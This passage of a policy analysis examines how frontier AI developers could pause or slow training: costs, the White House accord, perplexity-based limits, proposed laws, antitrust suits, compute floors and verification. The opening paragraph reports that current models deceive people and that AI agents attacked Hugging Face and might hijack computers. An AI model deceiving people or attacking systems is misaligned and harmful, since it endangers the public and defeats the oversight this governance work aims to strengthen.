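Amodei gives a reason to think that a slowdown would be worth its cost now, though it would not have been in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Current models do both, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried about waiting, because he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

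### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the other three layers.

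The accord sets no condition under which a company must stop training. The board committee must make sure that the company fixes any problems, which could mean stopping a run, but the company's own directors would decide. When Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, the company had already stopped training its most capable models with tools, and it did not restart until October 1. The accord did not require the other five companies to stop too.

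Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility that lawmakers would later make the measures law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated its goal as already achieved. Basu also reports that Altman planned to delay OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions." A company without public shareholders may find it easier to absorb the cost of a stop, whether or not its rivals also stop.

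### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. In September, Altman had asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards.

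OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure of capability. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

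Perplexity has a practical advantage as a trigger for stopping. A developer can measure it with little compute on any checkpoint during pretraining, and it usually falls smoothly, so the developer could predict weeks ahead when a run would reach the limit. The developer would then have time to finish its safeguards or find other work for the chips, which it would not have after a surprising result on a hacking test.

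Kaplan published Anthropic's scores on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI, but he doubted that the measure would work. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning (RL). The push toward RL is a serious problem because RL can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stop pretraining at the limit and keep adding dangerous abilities through RL.

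Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't propose where to set the first limit, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman also took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and it describes getting every frontier developer to agree as difficult.

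### What new laws might require

In his second essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei called a complete stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." But he outlined a law that would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company.

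A company would do its risk assessment at the start of training, so the government could block many dangerous runs before the company had much work to lose. A later order could still waste months of training. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring risk is so immature. Lifland would still rather give the government the power to block runs than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

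Amodei's law would also impose the 60-to-90-day wait on research with new models. The AI Futures Project estimated that such a wait, if applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company maintained it throughout.

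In the group's model, by contrast, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delayed the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. All these results are highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, the postponement gave rivals much less than six weeks of relative progress, but it was also an expensive way to slow AI down. A waiting period causes a longer delay and keeps the chips in use. However, Anthropic postponed pretraining mainly to improve its safeguards first, a benefit the model doesn't include.

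Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Because the limits would also apply to competitors, a developer that obeyed them would lose less business than one that slowed down alone. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. Developers would then bear more of the cost of an accident, which would strengthen the financial case for stopping.

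Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027 and the growth limits were among those measures, the limits would begin in mid-2028. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that models can handle would double five times by then, from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work. The limits would come far too late if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months. But the delay would make them easier for developers to plan for. Anthropic arranges its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could order fewer chips before the limits began.

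| Proposal | Who would stop or slow | Trigger | Who checks | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | All participating developers | One developer's model fails a set of tests | Depends on the version | By law in the strictest version |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody yet | None | Nobody yet | No |
| Amodei's September plan | Frontier companies, starting in democracies | Not specified | Embedded evaluators | Only the promise to admit evaluators |
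| White House accord | Nobody | None | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | "Morally" |
| OpenAI's shared limits | All frontier developers | A model reaches a limit before its safeguards are adequate | Not specified | No |
| Amodei's November principles | All frontier companies | Unacceptable risk, or a large gain in ability | Government, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | If Congress passes them |
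| SAFE AI Act draft | Companies under a government growth limit | Capabilities grow faster than the limit allows | Government evaluators | If Congress passes it |

### Is it legal for competitors to slow down together?

A joint slowdown without a law authorizing it exposes developers to lawsuits. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The claim rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs want an order against the alleged agreement and damages of three times the harm they can prove.

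They rely on the executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

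The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew of the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They note that Congress had passed no exemption and no agency had ordered the companies to slow down. Their use of Amodei's remark could discourage other executives from asking publicly whether a joint pause is legal.

To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed with each other. Companies may lawfully reach similar decisions on their own, and OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delays all look like separate decisions. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would restrict them all. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961, so the *Pacing the Frontier* letter carries little legal risk.

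The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be too dangerous to allow. A court might treat a temporary halt after a failed test differently, since it is much narrower than a permanent ban on bidding, but developers can't count on that.

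Damages could cancel the financial benefit of stopping together. If a joint stop cost consumers $100 million, treble damages would be $300 million. Split equally among four companies, that would be $75 million each, the amount the stop saved each developer in the opening example.

The White House accord probably doesn't solve the problem. It creates no legal requirements, so the companies would struggle to argue that the government had made them slow down. Constantin notes that in Europe there is nobody to ask for a waiver.

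Some critics don't want Congress to grant the industry an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and offer their own ideas for structuring safety talks. A law requiring a halt would avoid the need for a private agreement and let the government set the terms instead of the companies being restricted.

### Would a joint slowdown protect the leading companies?

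*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters, and had told investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* is blunter about Amodei, with a subtitle about doomsday fears that "conveniently crush his competition."

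A company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He objects mainly to letting the AI industry regulate itself.

The design of a slowdown determines how much it protects the leader. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If both stop for six weeks, the leader is still three months ahead when they restart, and it has spent those six weeks selling the best model on the market. But if a limit holds the leader at its current level for six weeks while it builds better safeguards, the follower can keep working and close half the gap. OpenAI's shared limits are therefore harder on the leader than a simultaneous stop.

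Compliance requirements could put small companies at a disadvantage, because audits, evaluators and risk assessments cost them a larger share of their budgets than they cost Anthropic. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leading developers.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman themselves say competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A long joint stop would put some of these benefits at risk, especially if a few companies kept much stronger models for their own use. This risk is smallest for short stops with a published trigger, because leading companies would have little time to profit from the stop.

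### Could a developer keep training in secret?

The pauses of 2026 show how little outsiders can see. Anthropic had probably been holding back some of its RL for weeks before it told anyone, and the public did not learn until October 23 that OpenAI had restarted on October 1. If rivals had agreed to stop only for as long as OpenAI did, they could have kept waiting for those three weeks while OpenAI trained.

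Pretraining on 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs a huge building and a lot of electricity. Outsiders already know where the big data centers are, but to verify a pause they would also need to know what the chips inside are doing. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognize from outside because much of it is inference, the same kind of work the chips do when serving customers.

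Embedded evaluators are a good way to check for undisclosed training runs at a company that admits them, because someone with an employee's access can look at the list of jobs on a cluster. They would be less useful if a developer trained on rented chips that the evaluators didn't know about. A law could require cloud companies to report large jobs, but smaller runs spread over several sites would still be hard to find.

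Detection also has to come with a penalty. If a developer that is caught loses whatever it gained, cheating pays when:

(1 − chance of being caught) × gain > chance of being caught × penalty

If a developer thinks only about money, would gain $100 million from a breach and has an even chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $100 million to deter it. With California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation, the chance of being caught would have to be about 99 percent. OpenAI's proposal has no penalty yet, and a company that breached the White House accord would suffer only damage to its reputation.

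### Developers outside the agreement

A joint stop protects its members only from losing ground to one another. How much they lose overall depends on the closest developer outside the agreement, and a single strong outsider can make them lose nearly as much as they would by stopping alone. If every US company joined, the closest outsiders would be Chinese developers.

Amodei believes the United States can slow down somewhat and stay ahead as long as it keeps restricting exports of advanced chips. He also wants it to negotiate with China on safety, and in November he praised the White House for setting up a hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents. He hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but by his own estimate US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Unless export controls widen that lead or Chinese developers also slow down, a US slowdown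 would use up the lead before he got the time he wants.

The AI Futures Project draws a stronger conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, which probably requires an international agreement. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

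The dispute is largely about how long safety research takes. If it needs only a few months, an agreement among US companies could provide that time. If it needs many years, only a deal with China can prevent the competitive loss, and the United States would bear that loss alone during the talks. A hotline for reporting incidents is weak evidence that China would accept such a deal. But refusal isn't certain, because a Chinese government that feared losing control of its own models would have a reason to negotiate.

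Developers would still have to pay for their compute under a successful agreement. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $71 million a day on research computing, so a year without AI research would free about $26 billion of capacity for other uses. It could offer more of that capacity to customers, but other developers could do the same, and prices would probably fall. A law against training might not release Anthropic from its contracts, because its suppliers could argue that the chips were still available for other work.

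## Proposals to put reserved chips to other use during a stop

A developer that stops a run still pays for the chips, but it can use them to serve customers or do safety research. In the two-week example, moving 80 percent of the chips to equally valuable work cuts the total cost from $184 million to $117 million. Both totals include the assumed $100 million for lost time.

Reuse on that scale is realistic when one run stops, because customers want more computing than the leading developers can supply. Reuse is much harder when a company has to stop most of its research at once. Preparation would make either kind of stop cheaper, but nobody is known to have tried some of the ideas, such as contracts that suspend rent after a safety stop.

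### The AI Futures Project's compute floors

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, contains the most detailed plan. It proposes that the US government require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power on inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The group offers these numbers as examples and calls its proposals tentative.

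Raising the customer floor to 100 percent would amount to a training pause, because chips serving customers can't train a model and the company would have to leave any others idle. It would have to stop its safety experiments too, unless the government made an exception. The group sees this version as a stopgap that a government could impose with little preparation and keep until auditors were ready to enforce the 70 and 25 percent floors.

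The floors would apply whether or not a model had failed a test. A developer could also adopt them as its plan for the chips once a halting condition is met. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggested something similar the same month. Under its plan, the government would set danger thresholds for AI research done by AI. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff toward inference, new applications or safety research.

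### How auditors would check compliance

Outside auditors or government officials would have the same access as a privileged employee, and would check that the jobs a company reported as customer inference came from outside customers. A company could still cheat by paying another firm to run its model, grade the output and sell it back as training data. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customers' data or on records of serving those customers.

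Safety research is harder to check because many projects improve safety and capabilities at once. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used its safety share for capabilities research would then pay for all the computing while its rivals got the results for free.

But researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant. The group would start with a floor of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

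Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post raised practical objections. One pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could withdraw such access when an audit threatened its training. Another replied that bank examiners have a legal right to enter. A third estimated that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years, though another noted that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

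### How much progress a developer would lose

The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the company's computing would, giving capabilities research and development (R&D) the equivalent of 10 percent. A related post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a modified version of the group's forecasting model to estimate that a tenfold cut in R&D computing would make progress about 6 times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is about fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI fully automates software engineering.

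Progress slows by less than the cut because researchers keep finding better methods, though more slowly. In the long run, the model implies:

slowdown = c^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b))

Here c is the factor by which R&D computing falls, a measures how strongly research depends on computing, and b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is very large, the slowdown equals c.

Anthropic used roughly two-thirds of its computing for R&D in the first half of 2026, so a drop to 10 percent would cut its R&D computing by a factor of about 6.7. The median estimate implies that progress scales with computing to the power of 0.78, which would make progress about 4.4 times slower. In the model, progress first slows by the full factor of 6.7 and then partly recovers. Over six weeks, Anthropic would make between 6 and 10 days of normal progress. The floors would keep its chips busy, but it would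 lose almost as much time as in a complete halt.

Researchers disagree about how much progress depends on computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that the growth of AI time horizons is proportional to the growth of computing, but its model excludes runaway progress from software improvements alone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett doubted that limits on computing alone would slow such work much. If Barnett is right, a developer would lose less progress under the floors, but safety researchers would also gain less time.

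The AI Futures Project also expects a fixed percentage to provide most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, but the group most wants to slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

### Would customers use the extra capacity?

A 70 percent floor would require Anthropic to more than double the share of its computing that serves customers. Stopping one run would shift much less. If serving customers takes a third of Anthropic's $107 million daily compute bill, moving the whole example cluster to that work would increase customer-serving computing by about 17 percent. A chart by Parekh shows Anthropic's total capacity growing from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026, a pace at which it grows by 17 percent in about six weeks.

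Many companies want to use AI models more than their usage limits allow. Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. The survey doesn't show how much more these companies would buy, and some may have hit limits only because they were on a cheap plan.

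Anthropic's prices leave room for a discount. If a third of its third-quarter compute spending went to serving customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $5 of revenue. Extra capacity could therefore earn a fifth of the average rate and still cover its rent. But if Anthropic had to halve all its prices to sell twice as much, its revenue wouldn't grow.

### Switching the chips and preparing for the next run

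Training clusters can run inference, because reinforcement learning already consists largely of inference. But serving customers requires outside connections, and OpenAI resumed training in October without internet access. Opening an isolated cluster to customers and then isolating it again could take time and create security risks. The easiest customer work to move would be discounted jobs for customers who can wait hours for results, because the developer could stop accepting those jobs when training resumes.

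The developer loses time moving the chips to other work and moving them back. If each move takes two days, a 14-day stop leaves 10 useful days, or 71 percent of the stop. A 42-day stop leaves 38 useful days, or 90 percent, and a four-day stop leaves none.

Some of the work done during a pause could speed up later training. According to the AI Futures Project, one of the biggest weaknesses of a pause is that companies might generate data in advance. If this shortened a later 100-day run by 10 days, the developer would recover most of the time lost to a two-week pause. The developer would then lose less by pausing, but the pause would also provide much less time than intended. Pretraining data would probably stay useful longer than RL attempts, which become less useful as the model changes.

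Revenue from customers can also help pay for the next run. Renting 70,000 of the example cluster's chips for two weeks costs $58.8 million. At Anthropic's average rate, using those chips to serve customers would bring in about $300 million, half the rent for a 100-day run on the whole cluster. The amount left for the next run would be lower, because the most eager customers already have capacity and Anthropic has other costs.

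In a pause lasting years, a buildup of chips could become dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes a separate AI Futures Project plan, under which the United States and China would pause software progress while continuing to add chips. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes a later burst of AI progress about five times faster. If the stock of chips grew a hundredfold and the deal then collapsed, the burst would be about 25 times faster. The stock would grow far too little during a two-week pause for this to matter.

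### What a developer can arrange beforehand

| Preparation | Cost it reduces | Who pays instead | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation dates in the schedule | Idle chips and unplanned delay | The developer, through a longer planned schedule | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Smaller trial runs | Stranded work | The developer, before the main run | OpenAI's smaller RL runs in August |
| A queue of safety work | Idle chips | The developer, in staff time | Anthropic's staff moves |
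| A right to defer chip orders | Payments during a long stop | Suppliers, whose sales become less certain | Anthropic's delayed chip orders |
| A right to sublet | Idle chips | The new tenant | None disclosed for a safety stop |
| A right to suspend payment after a safety stop | Rent on idle chips | The cloud company and its lenders | None disclosed; untested |

Anthropic waits after training a new model before using it to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) describes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. A developer could also schedule pauses during a run and have other jobs ready for the chips. A two-day pause on the example cluster would cost $2.4 million if 80 percent of the chips did equally valuable work. In a two-week stop with no other jobs ready, taking three days to switch the chips would add about $14 million. Planned pauses would therefore pay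 for themselves, counting only the cost of idle chips, if at least one in six led to a two-week stop.

A trial run that uses a tenth of the computing power of a $600 million run costs $60 million. If it can reveal a fault that would otherwise waste $300 million of training, it pays for itself on average when the chance of finding such a fault is at least 20 percent. Trials are better at finding grading mistakes than dangerous abilities, which may appear only in the full-size model.

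Safety work needs people as well as chips. A quarter of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter would have cost about $27 million a day, and a company could use that much well only if it had many experiments ready to run. Anthropic's transfer of technical staff to alignment work, described in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), should help it prepare such experiments. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now. A company that ran safety experiments all the time could expand them quickly during a stop.

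### Contracts that allow for a safety stop

Anthropic can already leave some contracts early, but mostly because of problems on the supplier's side. About $213.8 billion of its commitments carry a right to terminate or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding financing, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Only about $4.3 billion of that falls due by the end of September 2027, so ending those contracts would save little in the next year. In one example from Patience, Anthropic can terminate a $34.9 billion contract because Lambda, a smaller cloud company, missed a lease deadline.

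A right to defer orders is useful only if the developer uses it early enough. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build computing capacity. Developers will therefore have to decide earlier whether to defer.

A suspension clause would go further by cancelling the rent during a safety stop. In the two-week example, the developer would save $84 million in rent, leaving only the $100 million for lost time. If the chance of such a stop were 10 percent a year and the supplier couldn't rent the chips to anyone else, the supplier's expected loss would be $8.4 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the annual rent.

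Google or Microsoft could easily bear that loss. A smaller cloud company might struggle, because such companies often borrow against the promise of steady rent. Patience notes that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds already yield around 15 percent, which suggests that investors see a serious risk of default.

A clause that lets a developer suspend its chip reservation during a safety stop would need a strict trigger, because a developer with too many chips could otherwise call any slow month a safety stop. An outside auditor could confirm the test result that prompted the stop before the suspension began. Subletting the chips instead would avoid the supplier's loss from a suspension, but the most likely renters are other AI developers, and one of them might use the chips to train a competing model.

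### Could insurers, lenders or the public pay?

Ordinary business-interruption insurance covers income lost to events the owner doesn't choose, such as fires. A developer chooses its own tests and decides whether a model has failed, so an insurer would probably want an outside auditor. There are few frontier developers to share the risk, and one flaw could stop several of them at once.

According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in Lawfare in September that AI developers jointly own an insurer that would also enforce safety standards. The commenter presents the proposal as an extension of mandatory insurance, which would pay victims even if they didn't sue. Such an insurer could raise the premiums of a member that kept training after a bad test, which would give the member another reason to stop.

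A jointly owned insurer could also pay members that stop, though this is untested. In the earlier example, a developer that stops alone loses $100 million of business, $75 million of it to rivals. If rivals paid that $75 million back through the insurer, the developer would recover most of the cost of lost time. This would raise antitrust questions, and rivals would have little reason to join unless they expected to need payouts themselves.

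Lenders could agree not to treat a safety stop as a default, or suspend revenue targets while it lasts. No developer has disclosed such terms, but large developers may be able to get them. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Lenders would presumably charge higher interest for the extra risk.

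Anthropic doesn't need outside help with a short stop, since $84 million is less than a thousandth of the cash and short-term investments it held in September. Insurance and flexible loans would matter more to smaller developers, or in a stop lasting many months.

A government that ordered a stop could compensate the developer, which would make the order easier to accept but move the cost to taxpayers. Compensation could also encourage reckless starts, because a developer has less reason to prevent a stop that somebody else will pay for. For a developer that considers only its own finances, a precaution is worth paying for when:

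(1 − share covered) × reduction in the chance of a stop × cost of a stop > cost of the precaution

Suppose abandoning a run would cost a developer $300 million, and $40 million of extra testing beforehand would cut the chance of that from 30 to 10 percent. Without government cover, the testing saves the developer an average of $60 million, so the developer does it. If the government covers half the loss, the testing saves the developer only $30 million, so the developer skips it. If the government covers a quarter, the saving is $45 million and the testing is still worthwhile.

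Partial cover is therefore safer than full cover, and a simple way to limit cover would be to pay only for idle chips. In the two-week example with 80 percent reuse, the developer would receive $16.8 million and still bear the $100 million cost of lost time. It would have little reason to start a dangerous run carelessly, but stopping would still be expensive.
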